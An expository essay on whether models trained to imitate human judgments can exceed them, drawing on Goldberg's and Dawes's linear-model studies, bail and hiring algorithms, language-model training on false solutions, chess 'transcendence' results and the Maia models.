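The experts were 29 clinical psychologists, who judged 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis of either neurosis (in the terms of the day, disturbed but in touch with reality) or psychosis (out of touch with it). The psychologists saw each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire, but not the diagnosis, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

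Goldberg then fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings. Such a model multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results, and the fitting procedure finds the weights that come closest to the psychologist's ratings. It made no use of the true diagnoses, so each model was purely an imitator. Only afterwards did Goldberg compare everyone's predictions with the diagnoses. In the results, a correlation of 0 means that the predictions were useless, and 1 would mean that they were perfect:

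| Source of the predictions | Correlation with the true diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | .28 |
| Model of the typical psychologist | .31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Formula derived from real diagnoses | .44 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg fitted each model to a seventh of the cases and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate than the psychologist 79% of the time, so the advantage didn't depend on testing the models on the same patients used to fit them.

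To explain the result, Goldberg used the lens-model equation, which Kenneth Hammond and other psychologists had developed in the 1960s to split a judge's accuracy into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Every term is a correlation:

- $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true diagnoses;
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the true diagnoses and the best linear formula for predicting them;
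- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the best linear formula for predicting *them*, which is the model of the judge;
- $G$ is the correlation between the outputs of those two formulas, so it is 1 if the judge weights the scores in the ideal way;
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, so it is positive if the judge notices real patterns that a weighted sum can't express.

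The model of the judge follows its own formula perfectly, so $R_s$ becomes 1, the second half of the equation vanishes, and the model's accuracy is just $r_m = G R_e$. For the typical psychologist, $G$ was .68, $R_e$ was .46, $R_s$ was .77 and $C$ was .08, which gives

$$r_a \approx (.68 \times .46 \times .77) + (.08 \times .89 \times .64) \approx .24 + .05 = .29$$

$$r_m = .68 \times .46 \approx .31.$$

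(The measured figure for the psychologists was .28. The small difference arises because the inputs are averages over 29 people.)

So departing from their own formula lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about .07, from .31 to .24. They regained about .05 by noticing patterns that the formula missed. Their models did neither and were slightly more accurate overall. But for the 181 patients from one of the seven sources, the psychologists noticed more of these patterns ($C$ was .19) and were more accurate than their models (.20 versus .13).

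But $G$ is the same for the psychologist and the model, so imitating a judge removes inconsistency but leaves mistaken weights in place. The ideal linear formula would have reached .46, so the mistaken weights account for a loss of .15, about five times the model's gain over the psychologist.

The averaged ratings suggest that most of this mistake was shared. If each psychologist had weighted the scores wrongly in a different way, averaging the ratings of all 29 should have cancelled most of the error and brought $G$ close to 1, but $G$ rose only from .68 to .72. $R_s$ rose much more, from .77 to .89, as one would expect if averaging mainly removed random error. That also explains why a model of the average did no better than the average itself, since little random error was left to remove.

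Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in a 1965 book that a simulation of judges will have any misconceptions the judges share. The best of the 29 models reached .43, almost as good as the formula derived from real diagnoses, but Goldberg found no reliable way to tell which psychologist to imitate without knowing the diagnoses.

### Random weights do as well

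Robyn Dawes, a colleague of Goldberg's in Oregon, had explained such results by saying that experts follow sound principles inconsistently and a model extracts those principles. He withdrew this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) because it had occurred to him that any linear model might beat the experts, whether or not its weights came from an expert.

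To test this, Dawes had an assistant build 10,000 linear models for each of several prediction tasks, with weights drawn at random. Only the signs were fixed in advance, so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favor. Dawes also tried giving every variable the same weight. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports these average correlations with the true values:

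| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of ellipses under an invented rule | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

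Random weights predicted better than the judges on four tasks and equally well on the fifth. They also predicted better than the models of the judges on three of the five. In Goldberg's data, dividing the random-weight correlation of .30 by .46 gives a $G$ of about .65, slightly below the .68 for the models of trained psychologists.

Dawes explains that changing the weights in a sum matters less than one would think. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated scores measured on the same scale, the sums $2X + Y$ and $X + 2Y$ have a correlation of .80, even though each gives more weight to a different score. Choosing relevant variables and getting their signs right is therefore most of what a good formula requires.

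This undermines the idea that the model captures the expert's special skill. It doesn't contradict Goldberg's arithmetic, because a formula with random weights is perfectly consistent too. In these tasks, the useful things to learn from the experts were which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes thought people are good at this and bad at combining the facts afterwards.

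It also suggests that some shared errors reduce a model's accuracy more than others. A model that copies people will lose a little accuracy if they all give a score too much weight, but it can lose all of it if they all have the sign wrong, since $X + Y$ and $X - Y$ are uncorrelated. For example, a model that consistently imitates doctors who all mistake a warning sign for a reassuring one would be consistently wrong about that sign.

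Dawes knew of one published study in which the experts did better than the models. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and models of them were right 72% of the time. But some of the financial ratios in the study had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled these and fitted the models again, 72% of the models beat the officers they were modeled on. Predictions from a single ratio, assets to liabilities, were right 80% of the time, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

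### Decisions and outcomes on bail

In Goldberg's study, the formula derived from real diagnoses was far more accurate than the model of the typical psychologist. This suggests that training on what happened instead of on what people decided could remedy shared errors. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of training for bail decisions in New York City.

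Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law at the time, judges were supposed to base this decision only on the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. The researchers had records of about 555,000 such decisions from 2008 to 2013. Judges released 74% of the defendants, and 15% of those released missed a court date.

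Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on these outcomes, using each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. Its predictions differed most from the judges' decisions for high-risk defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, and 62.7% were arrested again before their case ended. So these defendants were high-risk, and the judges had information that could have revealed it.

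The researchers also trained a model of the judges' own decisions, which is closer to an action predictor. It learned to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, and never saw whether anyone came back to court. To compare it fairly with real judges, they used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random, depending on who is on duty. They began with the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released. They then jailed more of them on paper, either in the order that the model of the judges suggested or in order of predicted risk, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. Relative to the most lenient judges, missed court dates fell by:

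| Stricter group | Extra defendants jailed | Actual judges | Model of the judges | Model trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 points | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

This model, too, was more accurate than the judges it imitated. Part of the reason could be that it combined many judges' decisions, but the researchers found the same result when they modelled individual judges with large caseloads. Judges see things that aren't in the model's records, such as a defendant's manner in court, but on average this seems to have made them less accurate, as if they were responding to noise.

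In both rows, however, the model of the judges achieved only a third to a half of the improvement that came from training on outcomes. A shared error would show up roughly in the remaining gap. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges give too little weight to some recorded facts, such as a defendant's prior record, and a model of their decisions would learn to do the same. Some of the gap may not be error, because judges may also care about things other than court attendance, such as whether a defendant will lose a job. The researchers checked several such aims and found that ranking defendants by their risk of missing court also reduced arrests for violent crime, and could do so without increasing the share of black or Hispanic people in jail.

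Outcome data also has a gap, because nobody finds out whether a person the judge jailed would have come back to court. The model can therefore learn only from people whom judges released. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, which the records don't mention, and never release a young man who has one. The model's training data will include outcomes only for young men without tattoos, so it will underestimate the risk for those with tattoos.

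The comparison in the table avoids this problem because it only adds people to those jailed, and judges had released everyone it adds. Evaluating a policy that also frees people whom judges had jailed requires a guess about what those people would have done. If they would have behaved like similar defendants whom judges released, the outcome model could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. On the extreme assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, the cut is still 14.4%.

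Human inconsistency can help to fill this gap. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) analyses recruiters who are biased against some kind of applicant. If the recruiters are perfectly consistent, they never interview such people, and the data can't show that the bias is a mistake. If they sometimes interview one because of mood or chance, the data will show how a few of these applicants did. In Cowgill's mathematical model, an algorithm can remove a human bias only if the human decisions were inconsistent enough. Otherwise it preserves the bias or makes it worse.

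Cowgill then tested this at a large company hiring software engineers, where an algorithm trained on past interview results overruled human screeners in randomly chosen cases. Applicants favored only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive a job offer than those favored by both the algorithm and the screeners. The gains came mostly from applicants whom the screeners had judged with both bias and inconsistency, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges. So although random errors only do harm in a single judgment, they can be the only source of evidence against an error that people share.

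### False solutions that follow a rule

Text rarely comes with a diagnosis or a court record to check it against. One document often gives the right answer to a question while another gives a wrong one, and next-word prediction rewards a model for matching both. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether this training alone favors the right answer. He trained language models with 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters from scratch on mathematics problems with equal numbers of correct and incorrect worked solutions.

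For example, one problem asks for the simplest form of $3(2x+5) - 4x$, which is $2x + 15$. In one kind of training data, the wrong solutions contained a random slip, which might give $2x + 11$. In another, they all followed the same false rule, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket. That rule turns $3(2x+5)$ into $6x + 5$ and gives a final answer of $2x + 5$.

The usual way to measure a model's preference is to take one correct and one incorrect solution and see which the model finds more probable. Krestnikov points out that this flatters the truth when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a model merely copies the frequencies in its data, where half of the solutions are right and the other half are split evenly among ten different mistakes. It gives the right solution a probability of 0.5 and each mistake 0.05. The right solution wins every comparison by ten to one, though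 the model gives just as much probability to being wrong. The corrected measure adds up all the mistakes that could have occurred:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

For this model the share is $0.5/(0.5 + 10 \times 0.05) = 0.5$. A share above 0.5 therefore means that the model favors the correct solution more than its data do.

The correction makes a large difference. In one experiment, Krestnikov replaced a single false rule with two, assigning one at random to each problem. The correct solution's win rate in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, while its share stayed at 48%. An earlier version of the paper used that increase as its main evidence that training favors truth because truth is easier to compress, a claim Krestnikov has withdrawn.

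Some preference for the truth remains after the correction. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a 59.0% share against random slips, though the pairwise test had put it ahead 87.4% of the time. Smaller models scored below 50% on the same data. Very small models also assign probability to wrong answers they have never seen, so these scores don't show a preference for falsehoods. On related problems with no errors in the training data, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64%.

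When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model showed no such preference. The correct solution's share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The model had learned both the true rule and the false one and used them about equally often. Nothing in the data indicated which was right. It would go too far to say the model shares the error, because it hasn't replaced the true rule with the false one. It reproduces the error about half the time, and its outputs don't show whether it has an estimate of its own.

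A third kind of training data shows that variety alone doesn't get an error filtered out. Here the wrong solutions added an offset to a product, taken from a fixed table of ten. The offset looked haphazard, but the last digit of a number in the problem determined which one it was, so a model could learn to predict it. Krestnikov ran this test on larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters:

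| Wrong solutions in the training data | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| Random slips | 54.5–56.8% |
| One false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| Offset that one digit determines | 43.1–44.7% |

When the offset depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was again close to 50%. When it depended on every number in the problem, which the models never learned, the share was about the same as for random slips. This fits the example of the commuter's mood, in that a model keeps only the errors it can predict.

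Although the share was only 43%, the correct solution was still more probable than the false one that the rule produced, by about 65 to 35 in a model with 474 million parameters. The share fell below half because the model also gave some probability to other wrong answers, which may simply reflect greater uncertainty about the arithmetic.

Not every consistent rule escapes filtering. When the false rule only added the same constant to the first product in a calculation, the correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov doesn't know why this rule was different. His models are also far smaller than commercial ones, and almost all the evidence comes from artificial mathematics. He also ran a test on Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently in half of the text so that every "France" became "Japan". The models again showed no preference for the original version.

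All of these comparisons used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, but real text is often less balanced. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model with 86 million parameters still gave the correct one a 36% share, well above the 20% it would get if the model copied the frequencies. When the errors followed a consistent rule, the model favored whichever solution was more common. It gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. A widespread human misconception is usually consistent and common, so training on text alone does little to correct it.

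## Whether an imitator can outperform the people it learned from

Goldberg's models of psychologists were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Many people would expect a model that only copies people to perform no better than they do, a supposed limit called the *imitation ceiling*. Yudkowsky sums up their reasoning in a comment under his post on GPTs: an AI that learns to imitate human text never needs an ability that humans lack, so it won't acquire one. He doesn't think the ceiling exists, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

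Part of the disagreement is about how high the ceiling is supposed to be. It could be at any of three heights:

1. The model does no better than the average person in its training data.
2. The model does no better than the best person in its training data.
3. The model can answer only those questions that at least one person in its training data can answer, so its limit is everyone's knowledge combined.

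A quiz team whose members each know a different subject can break the second limit by outscoring its best member, even if it gives only answers that some member knew. To break the third limit, the team would have to give an answer that no member knew.

### Why a perfect imitator is only average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) treat the question formally in *Transcendence*. They start with $k$ people, whom they call experts regardless of skill. In situation $s$, expert $i$ takes action $a$ with probability $f_i(a \mid s)$. Every action earns a reward, and $R(f)$ is the average reward of someone who acts according to $f$ in the test situations. In every situation, each expert is equally likely to supply the action in the training data.

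The model gets unlimited data and can learn any distribution at all. It then minimises the cross-entropy loss by matching the average of the experts' probabilities:

$$q(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(a \mid s)$$

Transcendence means that the model earns more than the best expert, which breaks the second version of the ceiling:

$$R(q) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The first result that Zhang and colleagues prove is that this perfect imitator never achieves it. Sampling from $q$ amounts to picking an expert at random and letting that expert choose the action. The model's expected reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it:

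$$R(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Under these assumptions, even the first, lowest version of the ceiling is correct. The proof doesn't depend on how skilled the experts are, so a model incurs no penalty for perfectly imitating unskilled ones.

Real imitators can fall below the average. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post relays an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that every word a model generates takes it slightly further from the human text it learned from. For example, a model that plays chess and comments on the game may write that White has lost the queen when it is still on the board. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model has few examples of how to continue after it and tends to write as if the queen were gone.

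### Low temperature as a vote

A user doesn't have to sample from the learned probabilities as they stand. Most language models have a setting called temperature, written $\tau$, which changes them before an action is drawn:

$$q_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{q(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} q(a' \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's action probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make likely actions more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and as the temperature approaches 0, the model always takes its most probable action.

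Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal often reach the same chess position, in which one move wins. Ann finds it 45% of the time, Ben 40% and Cal 35%. When they miss it, each always plays their own blunder, different from the other two. A perfect imitator of all three gives the winning move a probability of 40%, and the blunders about 18%, 20% and 22%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the winning move 40% of the time, less often than Ann.

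At a temperature of 0.5 the formula squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The winning move now has a probability of

$$\frac{0.40^2}{0.40^2 + 0.183^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.217^2} \approx 0.57,$$

so the model already plays this position better than Ann. The next table continues the calculation, and repeats it for three players who are just as good as before but all make the same blunder:

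| Temperature | Winning move, different blunders | Winning move, same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts, though this vote adds up the probabilities the players give each move instead of counting each player's favourite. All three players blunder more often than not, and each one's most likely move is a different blunder, so counting favourites would give three blunders one vote each. The winning move is every player's second choice, but it has the highest total probability.

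In the right-hand column, the shared blunder wins the vote with 60% of the probability. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable action more common, so the model blunders more often, and at 0.5 it is already worse than Cal.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general rule of the same form. At a low enough temperature, a model outperforms the best expert it learned from exactly when always taking the most probable action would earn more than that expert does. They give two cases in which this happens. In the first, a single expert knows the right action but sometimes picks at random, somewhat as Goldberg's psychologists departed from their own formulas. In the second, each expert is perfect in one set of situations and guesses at random in all others.

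In the second case, suppose there are ten experts and 20 possible moves. In any given situation, one expert knows the right move and the other nine guess evenly among all 20. An imitator of the whole group gives the right move a probability of $0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145$ and every other move 0.045, so its most probable move is the right one. But people who don't know the answer seldom guess so evenly. If two of the nine share the same wrong opinion, their move gets 0.235 and the right one gets only 0.135.

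### The chess test

To test whether this works with real people's mistakes, Zhang and colleagues used games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the record of a game as text, one character at a time. The models received no board, no rules and no player ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers worked out each model's rating from 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

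At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. For the first model, that is a gain of about 500 points over the best players in its data, and a player with that advantage should score roughly 95% against the weaker player. At high temperatures the models didn't outperform the players they were trained on, as the proof predicts. The third model didn't do so at any temperature.

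The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games by the weakest-trained model and used Stockfish to estimate the model's chance of winning after the moves it would choose at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average from 37.8% to 40.0%, and the model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. In most positions the change made little difference, but in some it raised the chance of winning by more than five percentage points. This fits how weak players lose. They play passably for a while and then make one bad move that loses the game, and different players make different mistakes.

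Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a noisy version of a 1500 player, but that a 1500 player doesn't play like a noisy version of a 2000 player. If so, a vote among 1500-rated players wouldn't produce stronger play. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' moves did vary less as the maximum rating rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

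The explanation is plausible, but three datasets are weak evidence for it. The comparison covers mainly openings and endgames, because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique. It also measures only how much moves vary, which doesn't distinguish mistakes that cancel out from equally good moves. The similar final level of two models trained on quite different players is a little suspicious too. A small network that can't see the board might struggle to get much past 1500, whoever it learns from.

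Whatever the reason for the third model's result, the first two models are counterexamples to the second version of the ceiling, but not to the third version. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and weak players already found the winning moves in their experiment some of the time.

### Knowledge that no single person has

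The proof that a perfect imitator is only average assumes that everyone is equally likely to act in every situation. This assumption doesn't hold for writing, because people write more about what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops it and distinguishes three ways an imitator can outperform its best source: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization.

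The researchers tested all three in an invented world. They took the structure of a real network of facts (who was born where, who holds which job) and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts and had others wrong, with one person or country swapped for another. The researchers generated millions of paragraphs of simple sentences from the experts' beliefs, trained a language model on them, and asked it to complete facts.

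Denoising, the effect seen in the chess result, requires people's errors to be independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed near the individual experts' 20%. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth while the other 80 spread over many wrong names, so the right answer is the most common. With only five experts, one would give the right answer and four would give different wrong ones, so the answers would be nearly tied.

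Selection works even without a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If they write equally often about everything, a model that samples from its learned probabilities also scores 60%. But if 80% of the writing on each subject comes from the person who knows it, the model scores

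$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78.$$

For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both in this way requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0.$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is how well expert $a$ does on question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ is $a$'s share of the writing on that question. In words, experts who do better on a question must also tend to write more about it.

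In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave the experts knowledge of different ones. Each expert knew 1% of all the facts in one version and 10% in another. With enough experts, the model was nearly perfect in both versions, and it did better the more strictly the experts kept to their own subjects.

Selection matters because non-experts often share a misconception, which denoising can't remove. It can fail for the same reason, though, if the experts don't write enough. Imagine ten lawyers who know that a popular belief about contracts is false, and 100 other people who hold it. If each lawyer writes about contracts 20 times as often as each of the others, there are two correct passages for every wrong one, and the most probable answer is correct. If the lawyers write only five times as often, the misconception wins by two to one. Krestnikov's models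 likewise favored a consistent false rule once it was more common than the true one. (A model can do better if the text shows who is a lawyer and the user asks for a lawyer's answer.)

Generalization requires the model to answer a question that none of its sources could. One expert may know which town a singer comes from, and another which river runs through that town, but if nobody knows both, nobody can name the river in the singer's home town. Abreu and colleagues tested two-step questions like this on a model with a billion parameters. The experts in this test wrote only true facts. The training data also included 80,000 two-step facts for which a single expert knew both steps, to show the model what such questions look like.

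The model learned the individual facts almost perfectly but was much worse at combining them. It got 34% of the new two-step questions right, compared with 20% for a method that guesses from which names tend to occur together. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%. When it could write out the intermediate step first, it got more than 60%. Naming the town in that step splits a question that none of the model's sources can answer into two questions that some of them can, so the model again only has to select from what its sources know.

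| How the model beats its sources | What the data need | Average person | Best person | Everyone combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Errors that differ between people | Beaten | Beaten | Not beaten |
| Selection | People who write most about what they know | Beaten | Beaten | Not beaten |
| Generalization | Facts that fit together, and examples of joining them | Beaten | Beaten | Beaten |

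Counting everything that follows from people's combined knowledge as part of that knowledge would protect the third version of the ceiling, because the group would already have known the river in the singer's home town. It would also make the ceiling almost meaningless in mathematics, where every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept.

Voting, selection and generalization can't remove an error that every source shares. Voting returns the error because every source repeats it. Selection fails because no source is better informed. Generalization combines the false belief with true ones and passes the mistake on. If every source has the singer's home town wrong, even perfect reasoning leads to the wrong river. A conflicting fact elsewhere in the data, such as a baptism record from a different town, could help. Abreu and colleagues didn't test whether a model would detect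 such a conflict and resolve it in favor of the record.

### The errors of an era

David Silver, who helped develop the chess and Go program AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton think shared errors are a basic obstacle for imitators. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they imagine training an AI on human reasoning from different periods. An AI trained on the thoughts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things. A thousand years ago it might have appealed to God, 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics and 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. An AI that can't do this, they argue, will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

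Developers also train models on people's opinions of the models' answers. Silver and Sutton think this limits how well a model can do too, because it can't discover a good strategy that its human judges fail to appreciate. They recommend rewards that come from the consequences of an action, such as a report of how a cake tasted from someone who ate it, rather than approval from an expert who only read the recipe. Similarly, in the New York bail study, a model trained on whether defendants came back to court did better than a model of the judges' decisions.

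Text records outcomes as well as beliefs, as a chemist's results section does. A library from 1900 would contain many books of Newtonian physics, but also astronomers' measurements of Mercury, whose orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with general relativity, using observations that were decades old. So every physicist of an era can share an error while the evidence against it is already in print, and training a model to predict both the textbooks and the measurements may lead it to treat the two differently.

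Evidence from *BrainBench* suggests that language models learn from recorded outcomes. In this test, the test-taker sees two versions of the abstract of a recent neuroscience article, the original and one with a substantially different result, and has to pick the original. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* reports that the models did better than human experts. The later *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* gives the number of experts as 171 and describes the models' lead as large.

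The models had evidently learned regularities in how experiments turn out that individual neuroscientists knew less well. But the test can't show that the models avoided the field's shared errors. It counts an answer as right if it matches what the researchers published, so a model would score better by reproducing a shared misreading.

The reply to Silver and Sutton therefore only partly succeeds. It works for Mercury because astronomers had already observed the planet through telescopes. A library from 1700 would contain no measurements of atomic spectra, so a model could not learn from it which quantum theory was right, however cleverly it read the books. Someone has to do the experiment, and what people choose to measure depends on what they believe.

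### Results that no person had reached

By late 2026, AI systems had gone well beyond the third version of the ceiling. That September, OpenAI announced a solution to a problem open for about 90 years in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down. The proof shows that it can, because in a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, speeds can grow without limit in a finite time, although the total energy stays finite.

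About 10,000 copies of an internal model worked on the proof together, exchanging 2.7 million messages. They found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. The company's GPT-6 Astra model then spent 17 hours producing a version that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. Along the way, a group of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion.

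Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the result is controversial. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours, which it later connected to work by the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a different version of the problem without viscosity. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute affects who deserves credit, but it does little to support the third version of the ceiling, because people didn't already know a proof of the Navier–Stokes result itself.

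This success shouldn't be credited to imitation, though. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how it trained the internal model, but according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its reasoning models learn to reason by reinforcement learning, in which they try different strategies and learn to recognise their mistakes. Predicting human text is only the first part of their training.

Silver and Sutton describe a case in which imitation is easier to separate from learning through feedback. AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. An imitator learns from human proofs what a mathematician would write next, whereas the checker shows whether a step is valid, even one no mathematician would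 have thought of.

A checker can help even a model that has only learned to imitate. If the model produces a valid proof once in a thousand attempts, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of including one, and the checker can pick it out. Ten thousand attempts make success almost certain. The model is no better than before, but the system now has a source of information about what is true that doesn't depend on the people the model imitated.

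If a model's training rewarded correct results, we can't tell from a new theorem how far imitation alone would have got. Testing that would require giving the same problems to a model trained only to predict text, without a checker. The Navier–Stokes proof also didn't test whether a model can overcome a belief that everyone shares. OpenAI assigned some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, so the system could find the answer without first having to doubt what people expected.

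## What a chess model knows when it predicts a beginner's mistake

When a model trained on human chess games predicts that a beginner will leave a knight where the opponent can capture it without losing a piece in return, the model may have missed the attack on the knight, or it may represent the attack and predict that the beginner will overlook it. The prediction is the same in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

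Chess is a good place to study this question, for reasons given in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). Computers have played better than any human since about 2005, so a chess program (an "engine") can supply a near-perfect move to compare with the human one. The chess website Lichess had records of every position and move in more than a billion games. Its players ranged from beginners to the world champion, and each had a rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. The average rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected 182 million blunders from these records, defining a blunder as a move that cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

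A beginner at chess can see the whole board, unlike Dana, who hadn't heard that the bridge was closed. The beginner wrongly infers from the position that the knight is safe.

### Matching human moves

Weakening a chess engine doesn't make it err the way people do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited in how many moves ahead it could look. They matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero that learns by playing against itself, matched up to 46%, and its strong versions predicted players of all levels about equally well.

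The researchers then trained Leela's type of network to predict the moves in human games. They made nine models, called Maia, each from 12 million games between players in a single 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Each model best predicted the moves of players near its own band, and the highest accuracy was about 53%. Searching through possible continuations makes engines strong, but it lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Twelve million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength, so Maia's modest play is due more to its training objective than to a shortage of games.

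Nine separate models can give an implausible picture of how people improve, for example by predicting the right move at a rating of 1200, a blunder at 1300 and the right move again at 1400. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network, which was trained on 169 million games and takes both players' ratings as input. Giving a model the ability level of the person whose action it should predict is called *skill conditioning*. With the position fixed, changing the player's rating changed Maia-2's predicted move up to 22% of the time, and changing the opponent's rating changed it up to 6% of the time.

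*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, the latest version. It correctly predicted 57.1% of human moves in 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia models. Maia-2 was trained on slower games, and Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions as input. A score near 100% is unrealistic because even the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position.

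An imitator can also infer a player's skill from the game so far. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model to predict the next character in records of real games. The model received no rules or picture of the board, but probes could read the board state and the player's skill from its internal activity. Karvonen then added a pattern corresponding to skill to that activity, which raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times. Evidently, the model had been playing below its ability because it was continuing games as players of a certain standard would.

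### One position at eleven ratings

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses Maia-2 to compare two explanations of such weaker play. The first is that the network represents less at a low rating, so it misses the attack on the knight. The second is that the network represents the attack at every rating, but that representation affects its choice of move less when the rating is low. If the second explanation is right, Maia-2 reproduces the beginner's error even though it has the information that shows the move is a mistake.

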